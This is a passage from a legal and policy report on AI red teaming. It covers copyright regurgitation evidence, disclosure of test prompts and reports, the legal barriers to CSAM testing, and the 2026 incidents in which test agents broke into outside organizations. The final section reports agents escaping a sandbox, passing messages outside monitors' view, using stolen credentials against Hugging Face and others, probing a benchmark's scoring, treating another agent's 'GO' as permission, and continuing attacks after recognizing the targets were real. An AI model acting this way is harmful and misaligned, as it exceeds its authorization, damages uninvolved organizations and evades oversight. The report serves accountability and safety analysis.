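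In March, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more conversations. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), these dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to block regurgitation. The order matters because conversations recorded after a company adds a safeguard are weak evidence of how its product behaved without one. PPC Land reports that OpenAI's expert later reviewed 68 alleged regurgitations from 108 million conversations and concluded that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63.

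The publishers believe the evidence is still incomplete. In July, they accused OpenAI of violating court orders and failing to preserve conversations. The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026) asks the court to find that the records show "substantial and systematic" regurgitation, or would have shown it if OpenAI had produced them properly. If the court agreed, OpenAI could not argue otherwise. The New York Times (2026), in an article about its own lawsuit, reported that Steven Lieberman, a lawyer for the *Daily News* and other papers, accused the company of misleading the court for two years about its ability to search its data.

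If the court grants that request, OpenAI will not be able to use its figure of 24 copies in 20 million conversations to argue that regurgitation is rare. For now, the publishers are asking for summary judgment on outputs against Microsoft alone. They say the issue will not be ready for a decision against OpenAI until the court rules on sanctions.

OpenAI says that lawyers for the plaintiffs cited a key study without revealing that they had funded it, and that they withdrew the study after the court granted OpenAI's motion in October 2026. A judge can take a conflict of interest into account only if someone discloses it. Funding by a party does not make a result wrong, and every expert in the table worked for a party.

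The US government has taken OpenAI's side on training. In a statement to the court in September, it argued that judges should assess training separately from outputs and deal with any copied output through remedies aimed at outputs. Mondaq notes that the court does not have to follow that advice. If Stein follows it, even very successful adversarial prompts would have little effect on whether OpenAI was allowed to train on the articles.

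The publishers filed their opposition to the fair use motions in late October, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*. The court had not ruled by November 2, when Rijo (2026) reported on the case in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

### How other courts treated prompted output

*Concord v. Anthropic*, in the federal trial court for Northern California, raised the same problem as *Matthew Bender*. Music publishers sued Anthropic because Claude had reproduced song lyrics, but their own investigators had written the prompts that produced their examples. In March 2025, Judge Eumi Lee dismissed the claims that depended on infringement by users, because the publishers had not adequately alleged that any user had infringed. About a week later, Stein declined to dismiss similar claims in a case where the complaint also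 mentioned publicized infringement by users.

Lee let the music publishers revise their claims, and in October 2025 she allowed the revised claims to proceed. The publishers had added allegations that real users asked for lyrics. They also pointed to safeguards that Anthropic had built to keep Claude from reproducing lyrics, which supported the inference that Anthropic knew people were asking for them. Both rulings came before the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox*, so a plaintiff with the same evidence would now also have to meet the stricter rule on intent.

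The High Court in London had to distinguish contrived prompts from ordinary ones when Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its copyright claim over outputs during the trial, but continued to argue that images with imitations of its watermarks infringed its trademarks. Getty had generated examples for the case, some by using captions from its own website as prompts, and Stability objected that real users would not write such prompts.

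Justice Joanna Smith, who ruled in November 2025, looked for evidence that users in the United Kingdom had actually come across the watermarks. She found enough for some early versions of the software but not for later ones, and called her findings of infringement "historic and extremely limited in scope". She did not accept that users alone were responsible for a watermark. Stability had controlled which images the model learned from, and Getty's logo could appear when a user had asked only for a photograph of a garden.

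A week later, the Munich I Regional Court decided a case against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, had brought the case. OpenAI argued that users were responsible for what their prompts produced. The court held OpenAI responsible because simple prompts had been enough to get the lyrics, and OpenAI had chosen the training data and run the models. It also held that storing lyrics in a model in a form that someone can extract is itself a reproduction under copyright law. The decision was open to appeal.

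GEMA used its prompts to prove something about the model, so it mattered little that GEMA had written them. The claim in *Concord* was about what other people did, which an investigator's prompts could not prove on their own. Getty needed evidence of ordinary use because trademark law concerns what the public sees. Before writing any prompts, a tester who expects to end up in court should therefore decide which of these facts the results are meant to prove.

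In all three cases, a simple prompt made the stronger evidence, because it is more likely to resemble what users type and leaves less room to argue that the tester supplied the copied text. OpenAI's complaint about the Times has some merit, since a prompt that quotes three paragraphs of an article already supplies part of it. But if the output matches the next ten paragraphs word for word, the quotation in the prompt does not explain the match.

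### When testers must hand over their prompts

A plaintiff who shows a court 100 successful prompts gives the defendant a reason to ask for the unsuccessful ones. OpenAI asked for them in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a case in Northern California brought by the novelist Paul Tremblay and other authors. The plaintiffs' lawyers had asked ChatGPT to summarize their clients' books, and attached the summaries to the complaint to show that OpenAI had trained on the books.

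US courts protect work product, the material that a party, its lawyer or its consultant prepares for a lawsuit. The other side can normally get factual work product only if it has a substantial need and cannot obtain the equivalent without undue hardship. Judges protect a lawyer's opinions and mental impressions more strongly.

In June 2024, a magistrate judge ordered the authors to produce all the prompts and outputs from their testing, including attempts that failed to support their case. He treated the prompts mainly as facts, and held that the authors had given up protection by using some of them in the complaint. In August, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín reversed most of that order. She considered the prompts opinion work product, because the lawyers' choice of questions revealed how they thought about the case. The authors had to disclose the prompts, outputs and account settings behind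 the examples in the complaint, but could withhold the rest.

The distinction makes sense for lawyers, but it makes the evidence harder to judge. Without the failed attempts, OpenAI could not tell whether ChatGPT summarized the books reliably or whether the lawyers had kept prompting it until they got an accurate summary. Failed attempts could also show that the model invented details, which would suggest that it was guessing from reviews or the title.

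On the other hand, a complete list of attempts shows the lawyers' strategy, and a party that had to disclose every failure might test less. A developer also needs the list less than most opponents would. It has the model, including old versions that the public can no longer use, and may have the tester's conversations in its own records. OpenAI's claim that the Times made tens of thousands of attempts presumably came from such records. An outside plaintiff checking a developer's test has neither the model nor the records.

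OpenAI raised the issue again in the Times case in March 2026, when it asked Wang to order the publishers to produce the prompts and outputs used to create Exhibit J and to let it question the Times's consultant under oath, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). No ruling on the request appears to be public. *Tremblay* would support disclosing the material behind the 100 examples and keeping the rest secret, but Wang does not have to follow it because it is a trial court's decision from another district.

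Parties can keep less secret if they want an expert to testify, because the federal rules require expert witnesses to disclose the facts or data they considered in forming an opinion. This is partly why OpenAI can report how many prompts the publishers' experts used in 2026, while the number behind Exhibit J is still in dispute. A consultant who will not testify usually doesn't have to answer the other side's questions, so a careful legal team often has a consultant explore and a separate expert witness run the test it will present.

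An academic who tests a model for a research paper can't claim work-product protection, because she is not preparing for a lawsuit. If her results become important to someone else's case, either side could ask a court to order her to hand over her records. Some courts give researchers and journalists limited protection for unpublished material, but she can't rely on it. The best preparation is to keep a complete record of every attempt.

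### When developers must hand over red team reports

Plaintiffs can likewise demand red-team reports from a developer, whose own red team may have found the problem years before they did. A confidentiality agreement with the testers binds the people who signed it, but a judge can still order the company to produce the reports, usually under rules that limit who may read them.

Attorney-client privilege gives stronger protection, but only to confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. It does not cover the underlying facts. If a lawyer asks an engineer for a memo on a jailbreak, the memo may be privileged, but a court can still require the engineer to testify about what the model did. Work product protection depends on why someone wrote the document. A report the company would have produced in much the same form without a lawsuit generally does not qualify.

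Courts have rarely ruled on red team reports for AI models, but they have ruled on similar documents after data breaches. After hackers stole customer data from Capital One in 2019, a law firm asked the security company Mandiant to investigate. Capital One claimed that Mandiant's report was work product. A federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to produce it in 2020, because the bank already had a contract with Mandiant for such work and would have needed a similar report for business reasons. The bank had also shared the report with dozens of employees, several regulators and its accountant.

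After a data breach in 2013, the retailer Target ran two investigations: an ordinary inquiry into what had happened, and another to help its lawyers prepare for the lawsuits that customers had begun to file. In 2015, a federal court in Minnesota let Target keep most of the material from the second investigation secret, partly because the plaintiffs could get the facts from the first.

By this reasoning, an opposing party could demand records of most of the red teaming described in OpenAI's system cards in a lawsuit where they are relevant. OpenAI tests models before every major release to decide whether and how to release them, which is a business purpose, and sending a copy of the results to a lawyer would not change that. A test that lawyers commission after a lawsuit is filed, to find out whether the plaintiff's examples are genuine, is much more likely to stay secret. Developers therefore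 have an incentive to route sensitive testing through lawyers from the start, which could prevent engineers from reading the reports and fixing the problems they describe.

A developer can also lose protection for secret material by relying on it in its defense. In the same litigation, Wang found that OpenAI had lost protection for its lawyers' messages about deleting two datasets of books, partly because it had put its state of mind at issue by denying that it infringed willfully. She ordered OpenAI to hand over the messages and make its in-house lawyers available for questioning. On February 6, 2026, Stein ruled that the messages were still privileged, according to JD Supra's *IP Hot Topic*.

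That dispute was about legal advice rather than test results, but the principle matters to red teaming because OpenAI now argues that it built safeguards to prevent regurgitation. If a company asks a court to credit it for a safeguard, it will have trouble withholding the tests of how well that safeguard worked.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had talked with ChatGPT for months about his distress, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in a California state court that August. They allege that the chatbot encouraged his dependence on it and gave him harmful information, and that OpenAI cut short its safety testing to release GPT-4o sooner. Adam was using ChatGPT as an ordinary customer, not testing it.

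In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that it had caused his death and invoked its terms of use, as it had against the Times. The terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibited using the service for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that the complaint quoted parts of his conversations without necessary context. It gave the court the full transcripts under seal.

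The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that OpenAI was blaming a teenager for using ChatGPT the way the company designed it to work. The parents allege that the chatbot itself indicated how he could continue the conversations despite its safeguards. Both accounts come from court filings, and neither is a finding by a judge or jury.

OpenAI uses its terms of use for different purposes in the two cases. Against the Times, it argues that prompts that break the terms reveal little about ordinary use. In *Raine*, it argues that a breach by an ordinary user shifts responsibility away from the company. The second argument weakens the first, because if a teenager with no interest in testing got past the safeguards, there is reason to doubt that only testers write such prompts. The requests in the two cases were very different, however, so *Raine* does not show that ordinary users extract newspaper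 articles.

A user's breach of contract is also not a complete defense to a claim that a product was unsafe. Under California law, misuse generally defeats such a claim only if it was so unusual that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. Otherwise, the user's conduct can reduce the damages the manufacturer owes. OpenAI's internal test records could therefore matter more in *Raine* than in the copyright case. If a red team had reported that the safeguards could fail in long conversations with a person in distress, OpenAI would find it difficult to argue that such a failure was unforeseeable.

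## Testing for child sexual abuse imagery, which is illegal to produce

A developer of an image generator can foresee that some people will try to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM) with it, but cannot test for this in the usual way, because a successful attack would produce an illegal image. The developer cannot make such testing legal by giving permission, so even its own staff risk prosecution.

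Not testing a model also carries a legal risk. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) warns that developers, researchers and company representatives may face criminal liability for providing a model that other people use to make child sexual abuse material.

### What US federal law forbids

Federal law bans producing, distributing and possessing what the statutes call "child pornography". The definition covers sexually explicit images of real children, computer-generated images that an ordinary viewer would take for a real child, and images altered to show an identifiable child. Possession alone is punishable by up to 10 years in prison, and more if the child is under 12. A separate obscenity law covers some images in which no real child appears.

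The Constitution protects part of what these laws seem to cover. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down an earlier ban because it included images made without any real child. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, has written the main legal analyses of AI-generated imagery. In *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* (2024), she writes that the First Amendment protects some of this material but not, for example, faked pornographic images of teenage girls. In 2025 a federal trial judge in Wisconsin held that the First Amendment also protects possession, in one's own home, of obscene images of nonexistent children. The government appealed.

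A red team could not safely rely on these rulings, because its testers work in an office rather than at home and do not know whether an image will resemble a real child until the model generates it.

Federal law has no exception for research. The closest thing is a defense for someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, without letting anyone else see them. This suits a person who comes across an image by accident, not a red teamer who makes many attempts on purpose and keeps the results. The defense also applies only to possession, so it would not help someone accused of production.

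Online services that learn of apparent CSAM must also report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police, and preserve it for a year. They do not have to search for it. The law limits their liability for reporting and storing this material but does not let them produce it. Congress wrote the reporting duty with users in mind, so it is unclear whether a developer would have to report an image that its own tester had generated, thereby giving the authorities evidence against an employee.

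### The Stanford proposal for a safe harbor

Pfefferkorn and her colleagues studied how schools, platforms, police, legislators and victims are responding to AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Pfefferkorn's *Student Misuse of AI-Powered Undress Apps* says they conducted 52 interviews between June 2024 and May 2025. One of their main findings was that legal risk is hindering red teaming for CSAM at mainstream AI companies.

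Interviews cannot show how many flaws those companies would otherwise have found. But the fear is better founded than the one the Copyright Office dismissed in 2024, because the laws on CSAM plainly cover a tester who succeeds in making it.

The researchers want Congress to create a safe harbor for this one kind of test, as Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports. Arkansas has made an exception in its own law, but a state cannot stop federal prosecutors from bringing charges.

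Pfefferkorn repeated the call in *The New York Times* in January 2026, after xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualized images of people without their consent. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* quotes her argument that current law does not correctly distinguish well-intentioned testers from malicious users. She urged Congress to hold immediate hearings, according to Stanford HAI's page *Riana Pfefferkorn*.

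### Bills in Congress

No federal bill of 2025 or 2026 appears to offer that safe harbor. The nearest parallel is the Safe Cloud Storage Act, which would protect approved cloud companies from lawsuits and criminal charges when they store CSAM for law enforcement agencies, according to BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025). The Senate passed it on May 20, 2026, and the House received it the next day, but Congress Docket's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025) lists no further action. The vote shows that senators will exempt companies that handle this material for a public purpose, at least when the police already have it, but letting a company create new images is a bigger step.

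Other bills address the same harm. Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim proposed one to remove CSAM from AI training data, Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse* reported. No later progress seems to be public. A House bill, H.R. 1283, would prohibit child pornography produced with AI. In mid-June 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed its status as introduced. The SAFE AI Act, which a senator introduced on July 21, would bar federal agencies from using certain models, according to AIP's *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act of 2026* (2026).

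### The UK's power to authorize testers

The UK has gone further. English law already had a few narrow defenses. One covered people who needed to make an image to prevent or investigate a crime, but developers could not be sure a court would apply it to product testing. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk", so they could not check whether their safeguards worked.

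The Crime and Policing Bill already contained a power to authorize tests of programs for making child sexual abuse material (CSAM). On November 12, 2025, the government announced a broader power in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025). Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister in charge of the bill in the House of Lords, explains in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that the new version also covers advice to abusers, extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent. He told peers that testers could otherwise face prosecution for images they created during a test (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

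The bill became law on April 29, 2026. The table separates what Parliament decided from what it left to ministers.

| Subject | What the law says | What ministers still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Who may test | Only people whom the Secretary of State authorizes | Which ones; the government has mentioned AI developers, child protection charities and its own departments |
| Purpose | To find out whether someone made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or whether people can use it for that | Whether to change the list of offenses that the defense covers |
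| Safeguards | Authorizations may carry conditions | What the conditions are, and when to suspend or withdraw an authorization |
| Breach of conditions | Ministers may create new offenses, punishable only by a fine | Whether to create them |
| Scrutiny | Parliament must approve the regulations | Individual authorizations, on which Parliament does not vote |

The government will authorize only "a small number" of organizations to do this testing, according to AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*. AISI and the Home Office plan to consult companies, child safety groups, police and academics on the conditions. These should prevent leaks, set clear limits on each test and protect the testers' wellbeing.

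The same rules will apply throughout the UK. A committee of the Scottish Parliament noted that the Secretary of State must consult Scottish ministers but does not need their consent, even though Scotland could have passed its own law on the subject. The UK government replied that waiting for consent could slow the system and that separate powers could lead to different criteria in different places, according to the Scottish Parliament's *Third supplementary Legislative Consent Memorandum for the Crime and Policing Bill* (2026).

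The power took effect on June 29, 2026, but it only lets ministers create a defense through regulations. By late November there appeared to be no public record of such regulations or of an authorized tester. Until both exist, a British red team that generates an illegal image is in much the same legal position as before the announcement.

A red team's employer may be in a worse legal position than the team. Under another section of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which took effect on the same day, an organization is guilty of an offense if one of its senior managers commits it while acting within the scope of her authority. If a company's head of safety ordered an unauthorized test, both she and the company could be guilty.

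### Voluntary or required

The power does not oblige anyone to test, and Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who campaigns for children's safety online, called it "permission, not obligation", according to Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill*. She proposed Amendment 209, which would have made online services assess the risk that people could use them to create CSAM. Services under the Online Safety Act, the UK's main law on harmful online content, would have had two working days to report a risk to Ofcom, the act's regulator, according to UK Parliament's published text. Kidron also wanted them to reduce the risk within 14 days. Lord Clement-Jones, who supported her, described the amendment as a safeguard against an "innovation first, safety later" culture, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026).

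Two child protection charities also want testing to be mandatory. The NSPCC asked for this when the government announced the power, as The Decoder's *UK plans pre-release AI testing to prevent child abuse imagery* reported. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which finds CSAM online and gets it removed, argues in *AI-generated child sexual abuse* that developers should have to test every system before selling it. The IWF would gain work from such a rule if it became an authorized tester, which is likely, but it has decades of experience with the problem.

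The charities are right that a voluntary system will miss the companies that care least. But requiring companies to try to produce CSAM would be hard to combine with a short list of authorized testers, and many more people would have to handle the material. Amendment 209 avoided this problem by requiring a risk assessment, which a company can carry out without making an illegal image.

Ministers can still impose duties of this kind. The new act lets them amend the Online Safety Act to cover illegal AI-generated content. They must report to Parliament on their progress by December 31, 2026, unless they have published draft regulations by then.

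### What developers do instead

Without authorization, developers have to rely on methods that AISI calls "indirect and imperfect". Each covers part of the question.

| Substitute | What it can show | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing the training data | Whether the data contains known illegal images | Whether it contains unknown ones, or whether a model trained on clean data is safe |
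| Testing related lawful abilities separately | Whether the model has the general abilities that misuse would draw on | Whether a user could combine them, and how often |
| Testing the filters with image generation switched off | Whether the system recognizes and blocks a forbidden request | What the model would produce if the filter failed |
| Monitoring use after release | How real users try to misuse the product | What happens to copies that run outside the developer's control |

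In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that his audit of LAION-5B, a public dataset of links to images that developers had used to train image generators, had found more than 3,200 suspected items of CSAM. To avoid looking at the images himself, Thiel mostly compared their digital fingerprints with databases of known CSAM, and a Canadian child protection organization confirmed many of the matches. He and Pfefferkorn discuss the problem in Stanford Law School's *The Legal & Technical Challenges of Computer-Generated CSAM*.

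Fingerprints find only images that someone has already identified. Even a dataset with no abuse imagery would not remove the risk, because a generator can combine what it learned from separate, lawful pictures. For the same reason, developers test lawful abilities one at a time. The risk is lower if a model cannot produce any sexual images of adults, for instance, but the ability to produce them shows only that the danger is plausible.

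The substitutes also don't show well whether a fix has worked. Unlike the pharmacy's tester, the developer of an image generator cannot rerun old attacks and count the violations. It can count blocked requests, but it cannot lawfully look at what the model produces when a request gets through, so it has no attack success rate for child sexual abuse imagery.

AISI and Thorn, a child safety organization, have published a voluntary protocol for developers and the websites that host models. It covers a model's whole life, from design to the response to misuse. It also lists reliable detection of CSAM in training data and model outputs as an unsolved technical problem, so the audits and filters in the table are not fully reliable.

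### Whether authorized testing is worth the risk

The case for authorized testing is that offenders already use AI models to make this material, while the law stops the people who could fix the flaws from testing for them. AISI cites an IWF report that found 3,512 AI-generated abuse images on a single dark-web forum in one month. A supervised test might produce a few images that nobody circulates, and fixing the flaw could prevent many more. The trend is less clear than the government's headline suggests. The IWF confirmed such material on 426 web pages in the first ten months of 2025, up from 199 in the same period of 2024, but the number of images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560.

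The main objection is that even a secret test can do harm. Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt, in *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, write that with CSAM "the harm is done as soon as the content is created", whereas other synthetic content causes harm only when someone shares it. This objection is most persuasive when an image shows a real child's likeness, which a model may reproduce without the tester asking. The child has not consented and will probably never know. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) warns against claims that synthetic material is harmless and describes other harms, such as making abuse seem normal and drawing new people into offending. Those harms come mainly from circulation and use by people with a sexual interest in children, so they are a stronger objection to a careless test than to a closed one.

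Regulations could reduce the harm by requiring testers to use the substitutes first and to try to generate actual abuse imagery only when the result would change a decision. Software could judge most results and delete them immediately, so people would see few or no images, but nobody could check the software's mistakes without looking at the images. Testers would still need support, as OpenAI's invited experts do with less disturbing material.

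Someone might also seek authorization to obtain the material, or a company might use authorization to excuse careless work. A short list of approved organizations makes this less likely but, like the vetting that Longpre and colleagues proposed, excludes many independent researchers and reporters. The act leaves it to the regulations to decide what happens to a tester who breaks the conditions. She could lose the defense and face ordinary criminal penalties, including prison, or keep it and face only a fine, which would be far too light if she had kept images for herself.

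Testing should help most with products that a developer hosts and can keep fixing. AISI acknowledges that tests before release cannot fully prevent misuse, particularly of models that people can download, modify and run on their own computers. Many developers of hosted products are American, and a British authorization is no defense in a US court. A company with permission to test in London could still commit a federal crime by copying the results to a server in California.

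## The 2026 tests that broke into companies outside the test

In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into the systems of at least four outside organizations. A chatbot's harmful answer stays in the tester's records unless someone uses it, but an agent carries out tasks itself, so a mistake in setting up a test can harm people who never agreed to take part.

Suppose the pharmacy replaces its chatbot with an agent that can order medicine. With the pharmacy's permission, the tester sets up a pretend wholesaler and asks the agent to find a drug that is out of stock. If her test computer is connected to the internet by mistake, the agent might place an order with a real wholesaler that never agreed to the test, or use a password it finds online to get into that wholesaler's system.

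Testers can limit an agent by telling it what it may access and by running it in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that is supposed to block access to everything else. They often test hacking ability without the safeguards that customers' versions have, so the sandbox is the main protection for outsiders.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, during a test that OpenAI had commissioned and was running itself. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a secret string called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had solved 198 of the tasks. Some of these were impossible because nobody could exploit the flaw in the required way.

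OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. They could install software only through an internal service, which had its own internet connection. On July 8, an agent stuck on an impossible task used this service to leave a message that other agents could read. Over the next few days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

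The agents reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in the internal service. They then found Hugging Face users' login credentials already exposed online and used them together with flaws in Hugging Face's software. Between July 11 and 13, they ran code on 41 of its production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, OpenAI reported. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently related to hacking tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used it to launch attacks.

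OpenAI describes the attack mainly as cheating by agents that were looking for solutions online. According to METR, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task within hours of the first message. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and expected the scoring program to check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how the flag was obtained, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

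In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI had not known it was hacking and was just completing a task. The reasoning OpenAI published a month later contradicts the claim that it did not know. One agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another paused over the same concern, then resumed when a different agent posted the word "GO", which it treated as permission. Some agents refused to take part.

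### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity in its research systems, where agents had by then gained administrator access to a cluster of computers. On July 20, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and told the company. OpenAI informed the public on July 21.

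OpenAI had missed several chances to prevent this. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May 12, during training, and later that month an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff who responded traced the activity to ExploitGym agents using the software service as a message board. They advised that there was no need to stop the test. The agents' heavy use crashed the service on July 4. OpenAI repaired it, resumed its hacking tests on July 7, and lost control of the agents again the next day.

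OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for responding to the July crash did not understand the significance of the messages. If that is true, the people who knew about the messages either did not tell those leaders or did not convince them that the matter was serious, and better isolation alone would not fix that failure.

Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee on contract to METR spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand complete transcripts and invited them back twice when they pointed out gaps in the data. METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says nothing important was removed without a note in the text. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of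 the analysis to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable". The report is good evidence of what the agents under investigation did, but it does not assess OpenAI's response or planned fixes, which were outside the agreed scope.

### Three breaches in Irregular's test environment

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its records of 141,006 test runs for similar cases. It found six, about one in 23,500, in which a Claude model had broken into a real organization's systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The six runs affected three organizations.

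Anthropic had commissioned the tests, and Irregular, the security company that also tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, provided the environment. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a fictional company's computer and find a flag. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, Claude did have internet access, and neither company knew.

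| Model | What it did | Harm | What it did when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target | Took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5, in one run | Published a malicious software package in a public registry | The package ran on 15 real systems; Claude took a security company's credentials and used them to go further into its systems | Reasoned that it must be in a simulation after all, and continued |
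| An internal research model, in one run | Scanned about 9,000 targets and attacked one | Broke into a company's application | Stopped |

Irregular chose the fictional company's name, which matched a real company's web address. This would have been harmless if the sandbox had been cut off from the internet. Anthropic accepts that either it or Irregular could have prevented the breaches by checking the internet connections beforehand or watching the logs during the tests. It says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". A contract between them could decide who pays for a mistake, but it would not limit what an injured outsider could claim from either.

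The earliest breach happened in April. Anthropic began its review on July 23, only because of what had happened at OpenAI, and identified all three cases the next day. It told Irregular and tried to reach the victims on July 27, and published its account on July 30. The two organizations it had reached by then had not noticed the breaches and might never have found out without the review.

Anthropic considers the breaches closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. The argument is strong for the start of each run, because test environments contain realistic details on purpose and Claude had been told that nothing outside was real. But in all four Opus 4.7 runs, the model eventually identified the company's system as real and continued the attack. Mythos 5 first reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then took the computer's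 2026 date as a sign that the setting was fake. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 should not have gone to such lengths.

The newest of the three models was the only one that stopped. This fits Anthropic's hope that newer models behave better, but the company warns that these were three different tasks, not a controlled comparison. That model was run only once, so the result could easily be chance.

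OpenAI's agents had to break out of their sandbox, while Claude used a connection that someone had left open. That difference matters for deciding what to fix, but it matters little to the companies whose credentials the agents took.

### Permission, intent and outsiders

OpenAI and Anthropic could authorize attacks on their own systems but not on Hugging Face's. If an employee had deliberately done what the agents did, the case would be fairly simple, because using a stranger's credentials is the clearest kind of unauthorized access.

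Intent is hard to establish in these cases. Even the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's provision on reckless damage requires intentional access, and California's anti-hacking law requires a person to act knowingly. An AI agent cannot be a defendant, and there is no public evidence that anyone at either company told the agents to attack an outsider.

A prosecutor could use what OpenAI's staff knew by June 27 as evidence of carelessness, but staff could know that agents had left a sandbox without intending them to enter Hugging Face. The case against Anthropic would be weaker still, since it believed that its tests had no internet access.

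If liability depends on what employees knew, a company that monitors its tests closely creates more evidence against itself than one that does not. Claims that do not require intent, such as negligence, avoid this problem because a company can be at fault for failing to monitor.

### The lawsuits

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29, 2026. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST accuses the company of breaking California's anti-hacking law. LASST wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing computers without authorization, and does not ask for damages. It says it can sue because the attack forced it to divert staff and money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

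LASST relies partly on AB 316, a California law that bars companies from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm on its own. This rules out OpenAI's most obvious defense, but it may not establish the knowledge that the anti-hacking law requires. LASST may still have to show that someone at OpenAI had that knowledge, or persuade the court to treat the agents' conduct as the company's own.

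California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, chose claims that avoid much of this difficulty because he does not have to prove that anyone meant to attack Hugging Face. California sued OpenAI on November 16 and was the first state to sue over the attacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about how safely it tested its models. He argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

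The warnings in May and June support that argument. Bonta also writes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. That claim is open to dispute, because OpenAI says in its technical report that its own alert on July 19 started the investigation and that it then contacted Hugging Face about the credentials.

Bonta also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the time he sued, according to IBTimes UK. The outlet cautions that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. The incidents Bonta lists include attacks on the code repository RubyGems and on Australian government websites. No court has ruled on any of these allegations.

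California wants civil penalties of $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, which is very little for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, for example by treating each misleading statement as one. California also wants an order requiring OpenAI to develop and test its models safely, which would probably cost the company much more than the penalties.

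OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out the company over a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). He also pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had added. Anthropic's disclosure shows that OpenAI is not the only lab with the problem. But a failure can be negligent even if it is common, and the warnings in OpenAI's records were specific to its own test.

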